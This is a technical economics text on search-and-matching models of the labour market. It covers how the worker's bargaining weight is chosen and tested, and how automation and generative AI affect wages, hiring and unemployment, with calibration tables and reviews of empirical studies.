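Unemployment rises most when AI costs as much as a person. Firms then have no reason to dismiss anyone, but AI applicants still fill many openings before people reach them. Cheaper AI leads firms to expand, which creates more openings for people too. Firms expand more when their sales respond more strongly to price. When AI costs 70% of the wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 points if sales respond weakly to price and by 0.3 points if they respond very strongly.

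In this simulation, making it easier for people to find openings does not protect them from the effect of AI. AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points in the baseline, 4.8 points when matching is twice as efficient, and 3.4 points when it is half as efficient. Each figure is relative to the same labour market without AI, so the results do not mean that faster matching raises unemployment overall.

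Because the simulation holds wages fixed, it omits the wage losses of people who keep their jobs and the extra hiring that lower wages would encourage. The baseline search model gives an idea of how large the hiring effect can be. When matching efficiency falls to 0.53 and the wage adjusts to 0.930, unemployment rises from 5.0% to 9.5%. If the wage stayed at 0.961, firms would post fewer vacancies, the job-finding rate f would fall to 1.10 instead of 1.97, and unemployment would reach 16%.

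Fixing wages does not always exaggerate job losses. In Guimarães and Gil's model, automation makes jobs easier to find and bargained wages rise. Holding wages fixed leaves out this rise, so the effect on employment looks better than it would be under bargaining. A modeller who fixes wages for simplicity therefore first needs to know whether automation would raise or lower job finding.

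## Choosing the bargaining weight and testing the results against it

Most of the examples so far set the worker's bargaining weight β to 0.5, though there is little evidence for that value. Shimer also used it in 2003, calling it standard in "a literature that lacks any evidence to the contrary". Influential papers have since used values from 0.05 to 0.72. How much the choice matters depends on what else in the model changes with β.

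### What the weight does in the baseline example

The table varies β and keeps output, z, the discount rate and the separation rate at their baseline values. In the second column, the job-finding rate f stays at 3.942, and the third column gives the vacancy cost that would keep it there. In the last two columns, the vacancy cost stays at 0.039 and free entry determines f.

| β | Wage, f fixed | Vacancy cost that keeps f fixed | Wage, vacancy cost fixed | Unemployment, vacancy cost fixed |
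|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.634 | 0.362 | 0.842 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.239 | 0.887 | 1.8% |
| 0.17 | 0.844 | 0.155 | 0.915 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.961 | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.0045 | 0.987 | 14.1% |

With f fixed, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the wage by a third. With free entry and an unchanged vacancy cost, the wage falls by only an eighth. A low β makes hiring very profitable, so firms post vacancies until people find work in about three weeks, which improves workers' position in the bargain. At β = 0.9, firms post few vacancies, people search for more than nine months on average, and the wage is slightly lower than with f fixed.

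A reader who knows the job-finding rate f but not the true β should use the wage column that holds f fixed and accept the vacancy cost it implies. To find the effect of a change in β, perhaps from weaker unions, the reader should instead use the column that holds the vacancy cost fixed and lets f respond.

The third column also gives a first check on β. Under free entry, the cost of a hire equals the firm's gain from it, (1 − β)S. At β = 0.05 and z = 0.319, that is 1.43 years of a worker's output, which is implausibly high for recruiting one person. A β this low makes sense only if something else makes the surplus small.

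### Choosing the weight that makes search efficient

Many papers choose β using the Hosios condition (Hosios 1990), under which search is efficient when β equals η, the elasticity of matches with respect to unemployment.

To derive it, let Ω be the value to society of having one more person in work instead of unemployed. An additional vacancy fills at rate q, but it also takes some applicants away from other firms, so it adds only (1 − η)q matches to the total. Posting vacancies is worthwhile for society up to the point where

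κ = (1 − η)qΩ.

An additional job seeker likewise adds only ηf matches, because she takes some openings from other people. When she starts work, society gains y − z a year and loses those matches, so

Ω = (y − z)/(r + λ + ηf).

Firms in the market follow κ = (1 − β)qS, where S = (y − z)/(r + λ + βf). The two pairs of equations are the same if β = η. Shimer shows that this condition still holds when productivity and the separation rate change at random, provided the elasticity η is constant.

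If β is below η, firms post too many vacancies. In the baseline example, with η = 0.5 and a vacancy cost of 0.039, lowering β to 0.17 would reduce unemployment from 5.0% to 2.4% but raise yearly spending on vacancies from 0.030 to 0.067 per member of the labour force. Output plus the value of time out of work, less the cost of vacancies, would fall by 2%, so low unemployment is not a sign of efficiency in this model.

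The condition is convenient because it replaces a number that is hard to observe with one that economists can estimate from hiring data. But it describes how wages should be set, and Hornstein and colleagues see no clear reason to assume that real labour markets meet it. A worker and firm have no reason to consider how their bargain affects other people's search.

### Shimer against Hagedorn and Manovskii

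In the 2005 published version of his paper, Shimer reports that US market tightness is almost 20 times as volatile as labour productivity, while the standard search model predicts that the two are about equally volatile. He estimates η at 0.72, uses the Hosios condition to set β to the same value, and sets z to 0.40. This value of z is at least twice the share of wages that Hornstein and colleagues give for US unemployment benefits, but z also includes the value of leisure.

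Hagedorn and Manovskii (2008), in *The Cyclical Behavior of Equilibrium Unemployment and Vacancies Revisited*, kept the model but changed β and z. They chose the two values together so that the model matched the cost of creating vacancies and the way wages move over the business cycle. This gave a β of about 0.05 and a z of about 0.95, and with these values the model is consistent with the observed swings in unemployment and vacancies.

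The next table shows the effect of each number separately. It uses the quarterly rates that Hornstein and colleagues apply to both calibrations (r = 0.012, λ = 0.10, f = 1.35 and η = 0.72) and adds the two combinations that neither calibration uses. The last two columns give the effects of a permanent 1% rise in output.

| β | z | Wage | Cost of a hire, in weeks of output | Rise in wage | Rise in tightness |
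|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (Shimer) | 0.40 | 0.983 | 2.0 | 1.00% | 1.7% |
| 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.98% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.644 | 41 | 0.75% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 (Hagedorn and Manovskii) | 0.95 | 0.970 | 3.4 | 0.50% | 24% |

Most of the increase in volatility comes from z, because a high z leaves only a small surplus. The bargaining weight β mainly determines how much of the gain reaches wages. With free entry, one more unit of output raises the wage by

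β[η(r + λ) + f]/[η(r + λ) + βf].

This expression does not contain z, so data on how wages respond to productivity help determine β. Data on hiring costs or profits then determine z. An earlier version of Hagedorn and Manovskii's paper, which Hornstein and colleagues describe, used a profit share of 3% and a wage increase of 0.5% for each 1% rise in productivity.

The middle rows of the table show why the two parameters have to be chosen together. With the low β alone, a hire costs 41 weeks of output and firms keep more than a third of what workers produce. With the high z alone, a hire costs about one day's output. Shimer's pair and Hagedorn and Manovskii's pair both give reasonable hiring costs, and the wage level hardly distinguishes them, since it is 97% or 98% of output in either case. They differ in how much of a productivity gain the firm keeps. A 1% rise in output increases the firm's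 margin, y − w, by 1.2% with Shimer's values and by 17% with Hagedorn and Manovskii's.

The usual objection to Hagedorn and Manovskii's values is that they leave people almost indifferent between working and not working. An employed worker is only 2% of output better off per period than she would be at home. Unemployment then becomes extremely sensitive to policy, and Hornstein and colleagues conclude that a 15% rise in benefits would double it. (If the 15% applied to all of z, time out of work would be worth more than the job produces, and hiring would stop.)

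Shimer's target may also be too demanding for a model driven by productivity alone. In Hornstein and colleagues' data, the correlation between tightness and productivity is only 0.38. A 1% rise in productivity therefore goes with a rise of about 7% in tightness, and something else must cause the remaining fluctuations. At the rates in the table, a z of about 0.85 would produce that response with either value of β.

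Reproducing the volatility of unemployment is not strong evidence for a low β. *Nash Bargaining, Credible Bargaining and Efficiency wages in a matching model* estimates β and z from US data and arrives at almost the same values as Hagedorn and Manovskii. But because the Nash bargaining model has few parameters, it also implies other relationships between the data series, and the data overwhelmingly reject these. They also reject a version with credible bargaining, Hall and Milgrom's approach. A model of efficiency wages, in which firms pay more to motivate their workers, fits better and gives a lower and more plausible z.

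### Estimating the weight from firms' wages

Mengano uses a more direct method, comparing firms in the same industry and year. These firms have the same z and κθ in the textbook wage equation, so the difference in their wages should be β times the difference in their output per worker.

Mengano first estimates a production function to find how much an additional worker adds to each firm's output, then relates wages to this marginal product. Because wages and productivity can influence each other, he predicts each year's productivity from the previous year's and relates wages to the predicted part.

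Mengano's method gives a bargaining weight of 0.21 for the French economy as a whole, between his estimates of 0.17 for US manufacturing and 0.25 for French manufacturing. The US estimate comes from companies that chose to report wages, which employ about 37% of the manufacturing workers in his data. The method also assumes that firms and workers renegotiate pay every year. If pay responded with a delay, last year's productivity would affect this year's wage directly and the estimate would be wrong. Mengano gets similar results when he uses current productivity shocks instead, which lessens this concern.

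Another difficulty is that productive firms may employ more able people, who could also earn more elsewhere. The regression estimate of β could then include part of the return to ability. A single β also hides large differences between groups. Mengano finds that in France men's bargaining weight is more than double women's, and that non-routine occupations have the highest weights but also account for most of the decline since the 1990s.

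Mengano's estimates can justify a low β, but not the z of 0.95 that Hagedorn and Manovskii combine with it. His method does not estimate z, because z is the same for all the firms he compares. With β = 0.17 and z = 0.319, a hire in the baseline example costs seven months of output if f stays at 3.942. z would have to be 0.83 to bring that cost back to the eight weeks of output implied by β = 0.5.

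### A weight that changes over time

Mengano also estimates β separately for each decade. In US manufacturing it was about 0.16 in the 1960s, rose to 0.34 in the 1980s and fell below 0.15 in the 2010s. In the baseline example, with the vacancy cost held at 0.039, reducing β from 0.34 to 0.15 lowers the wage from 0.946 to 0.909 and unemployment from 3.6% to 2.2%. If f were held fixed, the wage would fall almost three times as far. The effects have the same direction in Mengano's own model, and he calculates that the decline in β can account for about 85% of the recent changes in US unemployment and the labour share.

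A study of automation that covers these decades and holds β constant could therefore mistake the effects of a change in bargaining for the effects of automation. The opposite mistake is also possible, because automation might itself change β.

Córdoba, Isojärvi and Li (2023), in *Endogenous Bargaining Power and Declining Labor Compensation Share*, offer one way for the weight to depend on the labour market. They replace the usual matching function with

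m = A·[a·u^φ + (1 − a)·v^φ]^(1/φ),

where a is the importance of job seekers in matching and φ measures how easily vacancies can substitute for them. The elasticity of matches with respect to unemployment is then no longer constant. If the Hosios condition holds, the worker's weight equals that elasticity:

β = a/[a + (1 − a)θ^φ].

When φ is negative, job seekers and vacancies complement each other, and β rises with tightness. In a tight market, job seekers are scarce and an additional one creates many matches, so efficiency requires giving workers a larger share.

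For example, suppose a = 0.5, φ = −0.5 and initial tightness is normalised to 1, so the baseline β is 0.5. If tightness falls by 70%, the job-finding rate halves and β falls to 0.35. The wage falls from 0.961 to 0.882, compared with 0.930 if β had stayed at 0.5. A model with a constant weight could therefore understate the wage loss by more than half when automation makes jobs harder to find.

Córdoba and colleagues calculate that US workers' bargaining weight fell by about 11% between 1980 and 2007, because a higher cost of posting vacancies reduced labour market tightness. The decline was around 17% for men, 1% for women with some college education, and 6% for other women. Their model explains 64% of the fall in the labour share over the period, compared with 28% for a version with a constant weight.

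The 11% is far smaller than the decline of more than half that Mengano estimates from the 1980s to the 2010s. Mengano infers β from wages, whereas Córdoba and colleagues calculate what β would be if the labour market were always efficient. They defend this assumption with a model in which firms advertise the share they offer and workers choose where to apply. If firms and workers instead bargain over wages after they meet, nothing makes β follow tightness in this way.

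### Does the weight change Wang and Wong's results?

Wang and Wong set β to 0.5 by the Hosios condition. Their prediction of large job losses requires that AI be worth more to the firm than the match is worth to both sides, so that R exceeds S. The simplest version of their model, in which output is constant and f is fixed, gives this condition in closed form. AI replaces workers if

(1 − z)/(r + λ + βf) < R.

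With their values, the critical weight is

β = [(1 − z)/R − (r + λ)]/f = (0.349 − 0.256)/3.942 = 0.024.

When β is above 0.024, firms replace workers whenever they can. The result therefore holds for every estimate of β discussed so far, including Hagedorn and Manovskii's 0.05. With Wang and Wong's alternative z of 0.54, firms would replace workers even at β = 0.

The bargaining weight matters more if the machine is worth less. If R were 0.5 instead of 1.949, because AI cost about three quarters of what it produced, the critical β would be 0.28. Firms would then keep their workers at Mengano's β of 0.17 and replace them at a β of 0.5.

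Workers with more bargaining power are easier to replace because β affects the replacement decision only through other jobs. If other employers give workers a large share, a worker's reservation wage is high and there is less to gain from keeping her in her current job. Raising the weight of one worker at one firm would change her pay but not S, so the decision to replace her would stay the same.

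In the middle outcome of Wang and Wong's model, the bargaining weight β has no effect on long-run employment, because δ/μ does not depend on how workers and firms divide the surplus. Wang and Wong find the same 23% job loss when they set β to 0.235 or 0.72 and adjust the vacancy cost to match the initial job-finding rate. AI ends up moderately less capable with the lower weight and more capable with the higher one.

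Wages do depend on β. If the long-run job-finding rate stays at its published value of 5.64, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.17 reduces a new hire's implied wage from 3.7 times output to 2.2 times. A robustness test limited to employment would not show this change.

### Why a very low weight allows more than one future

The weight can also determine whether the economy reaches the middle outcome at all. In the outcome with unbounded AI, output per worker grows at a rate g, which raises the surplus to

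S = (1 − z)/(r + λ + βf − g).

At Wang and Wong's values, the growth rate g would be about 15% a year. At β = 0.5, growth this fast raises the surplus only from 0.306 to 0.328, far below the machine's value of 1.949, so firms would still replace workers. At β = 0.05 the denominator is much smaller, so the same growth raises the surplus from 1.50 to 2.23. Firms then replace their workers if they expect no growth but keep them if they expect fast growth, and either expectation can turn out to be correct.

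With f fixed, both outcomes are possible when β is between 0.024 and 0.061. Wang and Wong find a similar result in their full model, where both are possible if firms hold 95% of the bargaining weight. At β = 0.1, unbounded AI would require the cost of AI to exceed about 30% of its output. In a more extreme case, with β = 0 and a much stronger effect of AI on output, they also find many possible paths along which employment and AI capability rise and fall before settling. These paths disappear when β is 0.25 or 0.5.

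Wang and Wong cite Hagedorn and Manovskii, whose calibration gives firms a bargaining weight of 94.8%, to show that a weight of 95% is plausible. But that calibration combines the weight with a z of about 0.95, while Wang and Wong keep z at 0.319. With both of Hagedorn and Manovskii's values, the surplus is too small to make unbounded AI possible. When the worker's weight is β = 0.052, unbounded AI requires z to be below about 0.39.

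Hiring costs raise a further doubt. For firms to keep their workers, S must be at least 1.949. At β = 0.05, a hire is then worth at least 1.85 years of output to the firm, and under free entry it must also cost that much. Hagedorn and Manovskii used data on vacancy costs to choose β, and the same kind of data would count against combining such a low β with such a large S. The model does allow two futures, but Hagedorn and Manovskii's β alone is weak evidence that the US economy faces that possibility.

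### Why the Hosios condition is no longer enough

When AI learns from workers, a filled job has a benefit that neither the worker nor the firm takes into account. What AI learns adds to a shared stock of knowledge that makes workers at every other firm more productive. It also gives other firms more chances to replace people.

Let G be the value to society of one more unit of AI capability, in units of a worker's output. If a steady path is reached, the joint surplus in the market satisfies

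(r + λ + βf − g)S = 1 − z + τ·max(R − S, 0),

where τ is the rate at which firms get a chance to replace a worker. The value to society of one more person in work satisfies

(r + λ + ηf − g)Ω = 1 − z + τ·max(R − Ω, 0) + μAG.

Setting β = η makes the left sides match, as in the basic model, but the last term remains. This term is the yearly value of what AI learns from one worker. Because firms leave it out, they undervalue jobs and post too few vacancies.

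Wang and Wong show that a subsidy of μAG for each filled job, together with β = η, corrects this. The government pays for it with a lump-sum tax on everyone. It makes no difference whether the firm or the worker receives the money, because the wage adjusts. In their simulation, the best subsidy rises over time and increases welfare by 26.6% at the start and 52.1% after two decades.

If the job-finding rate were fixed, changing β could substitute for the subsidy, because β would affect only the decision to replace workers. The firm's weight, 1 − β, would then have to equal μAG/Ω and change as AI developed. When firms choose how many vacancies to post, β has to equal η for them to post the right number, so correcting the value of a job needs a separate instrument.

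The policy subsidises jobs, but employment still settles at 73% in the long run because, at Wang and Wong's values, replacing workers is eventually efficient too. The subsidy raises employment in the meantime, which makes AI more capable. In the long run, people find work faster but also lose it more often. The welfare gain comes mainly from higher output, so it depends on uncertain estimates of how fast AI learns and how much it raises productivity.

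The calculation also assumes that β equals η before the subsidy begins. If β were 0.17, as Mengano estimates, firms would already have a reason to post too many vacancies. That would partly offset the distortion the subsidy is meant to correct, so a subsidy designed for β = 0.5 could be too large. Mengano proposes taxes on wages and profits to correct the excess vacancies.

### How to run a sensitivity test

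A test that changes only β can make results look more robust than they are. In the next example, automation lowers the value of a worker's output by 10%, as robots did for low-skilled workers in the example based on Cords and Prettner. The vacancy cost and z stay fixed when automation arrives. The rows differ in how the modeller sets up the economy before automation.

| Setup before automation | z | Vacancy cost | Cost of a hire, in months of output | Wage | Unemployment |
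|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.319 | 0.039 | 1.8 | 0.961 → 0.864 | 5.0% → 5.4% |
| β = 0.17, nothing else changed | 0.319 | 0.039 | 4.0 | 0.915 → 0.822 | 2.4% → 2.6% |
| β = 0.17, vacancy cost recalibrated | 0.319 | 0.155 | 7.3 | 0.844 → 0.758 | 5.0% → 5.4% |
| β = 0.17, z recalibrated | 0.829 | 0.039 | 1.8 | 0.961 → 0.877 | 5.0% → 8.2% |

The first and last rows start with the same wage, unemployment rate and hiring cost, but automation raises unemployment by 0.4 percentage points in the first and 3.2 in the last. Most of the difference comes from the higher z in the last row, so a test that changed only β would miss it. β appears to have little effect on the response to automation in the second and third rows, but the second starts from the wrong unemployment rate, and hiring in the third costs four times as much as in the first.

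A useful test includes these steps:

- Decide whether β is uncertain or actually changes. If it is uncertain, recalibrate the vacancy cost for each value so that the model starts from the observed job-finding rate. If it changes, as in Leduc and Liu's experiment with a lower weight, hold the vacancy cost fixed.
- Recalibrate z together with β, using evidence on hiring costs or profits, and check the resulting response of wages to productivity against data.
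- Hold the discount rate, the separation rate, the matching elasticity η and the parameters of the technology at the same values in every run.
- After automation arrives, keep the vacancy cost and z at their calibrated values, or let them grow with output by a stated rule. Choosing them again at this point would hide part of the effect.
- Include at least one low value of β, such as 0.17, and one run with β = η if the conclusions concern efficiency or policy.
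- Report the wage, the job-finding rate and unemployment before and after automation, along with the cost of a hire in units of output.
- If firms can replace workers in existing jobs, report S next to R, the value of β at which the decision changes, and whether more than one long-run outcome is possible.

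## Checking the bargained wage against evidence

A search model can reproduce unemployment, vacancies and hiring costs and still be wrong about how workers and firms set pay. To test the bargained wage, researchers need cases where a worker's outside option changes while her output stays the same.

### Wages and unemployment benefits

Higher unemployment benefits raise z without changing what anyone produces. In *Wages and the value of nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) studied four Austrian reforms of benefit levels and followed the pay of people employed at the time. They calculated that Nash bargaining predicts a pay rise of 0.24 to 0.48 units for each extra unit of benefits. They estimated a rise of less than 0.01 and could rule out anything above 0.03.

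The predicted response depends heavily on β. The next table gives it at the baseline rates, with the job-finding rate f held at 3.942.

| β | Rise in pay if one worker's z rises by 1 | Rise in pay if every worker's z rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last column is larger because other employers then pay more too.

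In this example, a response of 0.24 to 0.48 corresponds to a β between 0.06 and 0.16, slightly below Mengano's estimates. To keep the response under 0.03, β would have to be at least 0.66, or 0.79 if jobs took six months to find instead of three. Comparisons between firms therefore suggest that workers get a small share of the surplus, while the Austrian result suggests a large one, and no single β fits both. This conflict is stronger evidence against the Nash formula than the Austrian result alone, because a model with β = 0.5 predicts a response of only 0.06.

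Jäger and colleagues also find no response among people hired out of unemployment, whose pay is newly set. This suggests that the lack of response is not just a result of employers leaving existing contracts unchanged after a reform. Pay also did not respond among low-paid workers or those likely to spend a long time unemployed if they lost their jobs, so it is hard to argue that unemployment was too remote a prospect to matter.

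Whether Hall and Milgrom's model, in which the costs of delay replace much of the threat of unemployment, does better depends on whether the worker receives benefits while the talks continue. If she does, higher benefits make delay less costly for her, and each extra unit of benefits raises pay by 0.25 with the parameters used earlier. Otherwise, the increase is 0.03, at the edge of the range consistent with the Austrian data.

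### Wages over the business cycle

Knowles and Lupoli (2023), in *The Nash Wage Elasticity and its Business Cycle Implications*, test the whole formula instead of one outside option. They show that a large class of search models with Nash bargaining leads to the same wage equation, whatever shocks drive the economy. They use this equation to calculate what US wages would have been in each period under Nash bargaining, and compare the results with actual wages. The Nash wage elasticity is the percentage change in the actual wage when the calculated wage changes by 1%. It would be 1 if workers and firms bargained this way.

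Knowles and Lupoli run 180 regressions, which differ in how they measure wages, hiring costs and the value of time out of work. Most of the elasticity estimates are between 0 and 0.1, for new hires as well as for people who stay in their jobs. Estimates exceed 0.65 only when the regression uses the wage series that moves most with the business cycle and also assumes a high value of time out of work, very large fixed hiring costs, or both.

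The estimates are low because the calculated wage swings so much. In the baseline example with free entry, tightness halves only if output per worker falls from 1 to 0.68, and the bargained wage then falls by about a third, from 0.96 to 0.65. In the data, tightness is far more volatile than productivity, as Shimer found, and wages do not fall by a third in recessions.

In a simple search model, Knowles and Lupoli find that wages as rigid as they estimate make unemployment more than seven times as volatile as Nash-bargained wages do. Even then, productivity shocks account for only about half of the volatility in the data. Rigid wages would have a similar effect in a model of automation. Halving the job-finding rate lowers the baseline Nash wage by 3.2%, but with an elasticity of 0.1, actual pay would fall by only 0.3%. Firms would then have less reason to hire, so more of the damage would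 come as unemployment.

This evidence concerns booms and recessions, which usually pass within a few years, so it may be a poor guide to a change that lasts for decades. If pay rose only a tenth as much as the Nash wage in the long run, a century of productivity growth would have made hiring enormously profitable and nearly eliminated unemployment. A modeller could therefore use rigid wages for the first few years of automation and bargained wages for the long run, though nobody has established how long the transition takes.

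### Better jobs elsewhere

Wages seem to respond more when the outside option is another job. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, used Danish records to identify workers whose former colleagues had moved to firms that were now expanding. These workers, who were likely to hear about the openings, changed jobs more often, and their pay rose. It took a smaller improvement in outside opportunities to raise workers' pay than to make them move, so some apparently used the news to negotiate with their current employer.

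These results are easier to reconcile with the Austrian ones than they seem, because the reservation wage depends mostly on pay in other jobs. With β = 0.5, one more unit of pay at all the other firms that might hire a worker raises her wage by 0.47, while one more unit of benefits raises it by 0.03. If automation mainly changes what other employers offer, the Austrian result is less of a problem for the model than for predictions about benefits.

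But wages can respond to outside jobs even if workers don't bargain. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) surveys estimates of how many workers a firm would lose if it cut pay and other firms did not. The median elasticity is about 2, so a firm that cut pay by 10% would lose about 20% of its workers. With that elasticity, a firm that posts the most profitable wage would pay two thirds of what an additional worker produces. If automation closed other employers and the elasticity fell to 1.5, the share would fall to 60% without any negotiation.

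Caldwell and colleagues also explain why pay may not follow outside options. At one large retailer, a worker's chance of quitting depended strongly on what close colleagues earned but only weakly on pay in the surrounding market. Some firms also pay the same wage at all their locations. If a warehouse in one town automates, a national chain might therefore leave wages at its shop there unchanged, even though the staff have lost an alternative.

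### Pay under the threat of automation

Arnoud asks whether the possibility of automation lowers pay before firms install any machines. He combines the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, with an index of how easily machines could do the work of each occupation. He finds that being easier to automate lowers a job's pay, and that the effect is stronger in labour markets with more union activity.

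Arnoud also finds that experience in a threatened occupation adds less to pay. The worker's alternatives explain this better than the firm's threat point alone. If experience raises her output and leaves the value of the machine unchanged, the bargain still gives her a share β of the gain. But a threat to the whole occupation could make other employers value her experience less. In the baseline example, experience raises pay almost twice as much if every employer values it as it does if only her current employer does.

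Byambasuren studies markdowns instead of wages in German manufacturing from 1997 to 2018. A markdown is the revenue an additional worker brings in, divided by her wage. The average plant has a markdown of 1.27, so its workers receive 79 cents of each additional euro they generate.

To measure the threat, he divides the national increase in car-industry robots among districts according to how many car workers each had. A local boom could affect both robots and pay, so he uses only the variation predicted by robot purchases in six other European countries.

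He finds no effect on the average worker's markdown. The estimated effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers is 0.0001, with a standard error of 0.0035. The effect is clear for routine workers in East German districts with low union coverage, whose markdown rises by 0.05 with the same increase. In districts with high coverage, the estimates are about a tenth as large and not statistically significant. A rise of 0.05 from the national average for routine workers would reduce their share of each additional euro from 77 cents to about 75. Robots per 1,000 workers grew by 0.25 a year on average, so an increase of one took about four years.

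The estimate comes from 527 yearly observations of districts. It doubles when Byambasuren assumes that East and West German plants share a production technology. When he also includes robots in other industries, the estimate is similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

It is also unclear whether pay fell. A markdown can rise because the wage falls or because workers bring in more revenue. Pay would have to fall by almost 4% to raise the markdown by 0.05 on its own. He estimates that pay for routine workers in these districts fell by 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.9%, so most of the rise in the markdown probably came from higher revenue per worker. The bargaining formula allows this, since a machine that raises output and the firm's outside option by similar amounts leaves the wage unchanged. The robots may therefore have kept workers from sharing in the extra revenue without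 reducing their pay.

Byambasuren attributes the effect to the threat of robots because his measure of exposure does not predict how many robots local plants used, and controlling for actual use leaves his estimates unchanged. But his data on robot use begin in 2014, while his plant-level analysis finds the effect concentrated before 2009. There was no measurable effect in low-union eastern districts from 2014 to 2018, so these checks cannot show whether threatened or installed robots caused the earlier effect.

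### Why unions could make the effect larger or smaller

Arnoud finds a larger effect where unions are stronger, while Byambasuren finds a larger effect where they are weaker. The bargained wage fits Arnoud's finding if a stronger union means a higher β. When one firm gets a machine, each unit of the machine's value lowers the wage by β, so workers with a stronger union have more to lose.

In Byambasuren's bargaining model, too, routine workers lose more where workers are stronger, although he finds that they lose more in districts with weak unions. The firm negotiates separately with routine and non-routine workers. If both groups have a bargaining weight of 0.5, each unit the machine adds to the firm's fallback profit reduces routine pay by 0.67. If both have a weight of 0.2, the reduction is 0.21. The model explains why routine workers lose while others might gain, but not the union result.

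His result makes more sense if robots also worsened workers' alternatives. He raises this possibility, since people who lose jobs at plants with robots become available to other employers. Workers in East Germany also had fewer employers to choose from and were reluctant to move away. The next table shows how much different changes lower the baseline wage, with f held fixed in the rows about machines.

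| Change | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm gets a machine worth 0.04 a year | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Every firm gets such a machine | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Jobs take twice as long to find | 0.081 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

Only slower job finding hurts workers with a low β more than those with a high β. It can produce a gap as large as the one between his high-union and low-union districts. The middle row matters because his exposure measure covers whole districts. If robots improved every local firm's outside option, union strength should have made little difference.

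Wage bargaining also differs between the two countries. German unions mostly negotiate with employers' associations for a whole industry and region. These agreements set minimum pay, so a single plant cannot easily pay less by threatening to use a robot. In 2018 these and other collective agreements covered about 48% of the workforce in western Germany and 35% in eastern Germany. A pay floor would protect workers in covered plants whatever their β. In the United States, bargaining usually takes place with individual employers, so the threat of the firm's own machine is more relevant.

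Strikes could also explain Arnoud's result. Automation makes a strike less costly for an employer because machines can keep working (*Unions and robots*). This improves the firm's position most where workers could otherwise have stopped production together, since a single employee who refuses an offer has much less power to lose.

*Automation and occupational wage trends* offers some support for the view that unions protect workers in automatable jobs. In data from 15 countries and the 50 US states since the 1980s, it finds that falling bargaining coverage goes with slower relative wage growth in these jobs. But unions could raise pay there for many reasons, so this result does not measure how they change the effect of a threat. A direct test would compare similar workers under both kinds of bargaining and record separately what the firm could do with a machine and how easily the workers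 could find other jobs.

### Automating the jobs that pay more than workers' alternatives

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study rents, the amount by which a job pays more than its workers could earn elsewhere. In their model, firms automate high-rent jobs first because replacing those workers saves the most money. Using US data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that lost rents account for about a fifth of automation's contribution to the growing wage gaps between groups of workers.

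In a search model, the worker's gain from a match is a rent, but under Nash bargaining a high rent gives a firm no reason to replace anyone. In the baseline match, the worker and the firm split a surplus of 0.306 equally, so each gains 0.153. Suppose a machine is worth 0.2 to the firm. At the existing wage, the firm would gain 0.047 by replacing the worker, and she would lose 0.153, over three times as much. If they could renegotiate, she would accept a lower wage, keep a gain of 0.053 and stay. The firm would replace her only if the machine were worth more than 0.306.

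Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence and the low elasticity that Knowles and Lupoli estimate therefore fit better with wages that do not fall when a machine becomes available. If wages do not adjust, the firm replaces the worker when R > J instead of when R > S. In the example, this halves the value a machine needs before the firm installs it. A higher β then makes replacement more likely at an individual firm, because the firm earns less profit from the worker.

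Other evidence that well-paid workers lose most may have a different explanation. Kogan and his co-authors follow individual earnings and find that, after advances in technology related to their occupations, older, less educated and more highly paid workers have larger losses. They explain this with a model in which new technology makes existing skills obsolete. A worker who loses a rent can still earn what similar people earn elsewhere, but if her skill has become obsolete, other employers will also pay less for it, so both y and her reservation wage fall. Comparing displaced workers with people who have the same skills but never held the better-paid jobs could help separate the two explanations.

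### Generative AI, hiring and pay since 2022

So far, generative AI seems to have affected hiring more than pay. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, score each person in the Current Population Survey by how many of their occupation's tasks a large language model could speed up substantially. They also measure how often job ads in each industry ask for AI skills, as a sign of actual use.

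Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and bookkeeping, and by 0.4 points in the least exposed. Most of the difference came from slower job finding. The job-loss rate rose only slightly more among the most exposed workers than among others.

After language models arrived, pay still grew faster in more exposed occupations, but by a smaller margin. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.79 percentage points more wage growth a year before they arrived, and about 0.40 points afterwards. Over three years, this drop adds up to about 1.2% of pay.

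The baseline model can help interpret this combination. The next table gives different ways to raise unemployment from 5.0% to 6.4%, which requires the job-finding rate to fall from 3.94 to 3.03. Free entry determines vacancies in each case.

| Cause | Wage setting | Output | Wage | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed work loses value | Nash bargaining | −27% | −27% | −41% |
| Exposed work loses value | Wage stays fixed | −0.9% | 0 | −41% |
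| Matching becomes less efficient | Nash bargaining | 0 | −1.1% | −3% |

Pay has not fallen by anything close to 27%, so lower demand for exposed workers cannot explain the figures if wages follow the Nash formula. With a fixed wage, a fall of less than 1% in the value of their work is enough to explain them, because it removes almost a quarter of the firm's small profit from each job. Less efficient matching could also explain slower hiring with little change in pay. But Ahn and Carollo find that since 2023 the market for highly exposed workers in industries that use AI has been slacker than before the pandemic, while tightness for less exposed workers has largely recovered. This favours weaker demand combined with rigid wages.

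The pattern looks more like the case in *Displacement Is Endogenous* in which AI applicants fill openings but firms dismiss nobody. It does not look like the start of Wang and Wong's simulation, in which job losses triple and people then find new work faster. Lower pay with stable or stronger hiring would suggest that firms were using the option to automate as a bargaining threat. The slowdown in wage growth could partly reflect this, but it is too small to identify the cause.

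The pay of new hires offers another test of Wang and Wong's model, which implies a starting premium of about 43% of output for exposed workers. After 2022, exposed workers who changed employers received larger raises than before, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. In industries that used more AI, however, workers who changed employers gained less than before. Even the 5-point estimate is far below the model's premium.

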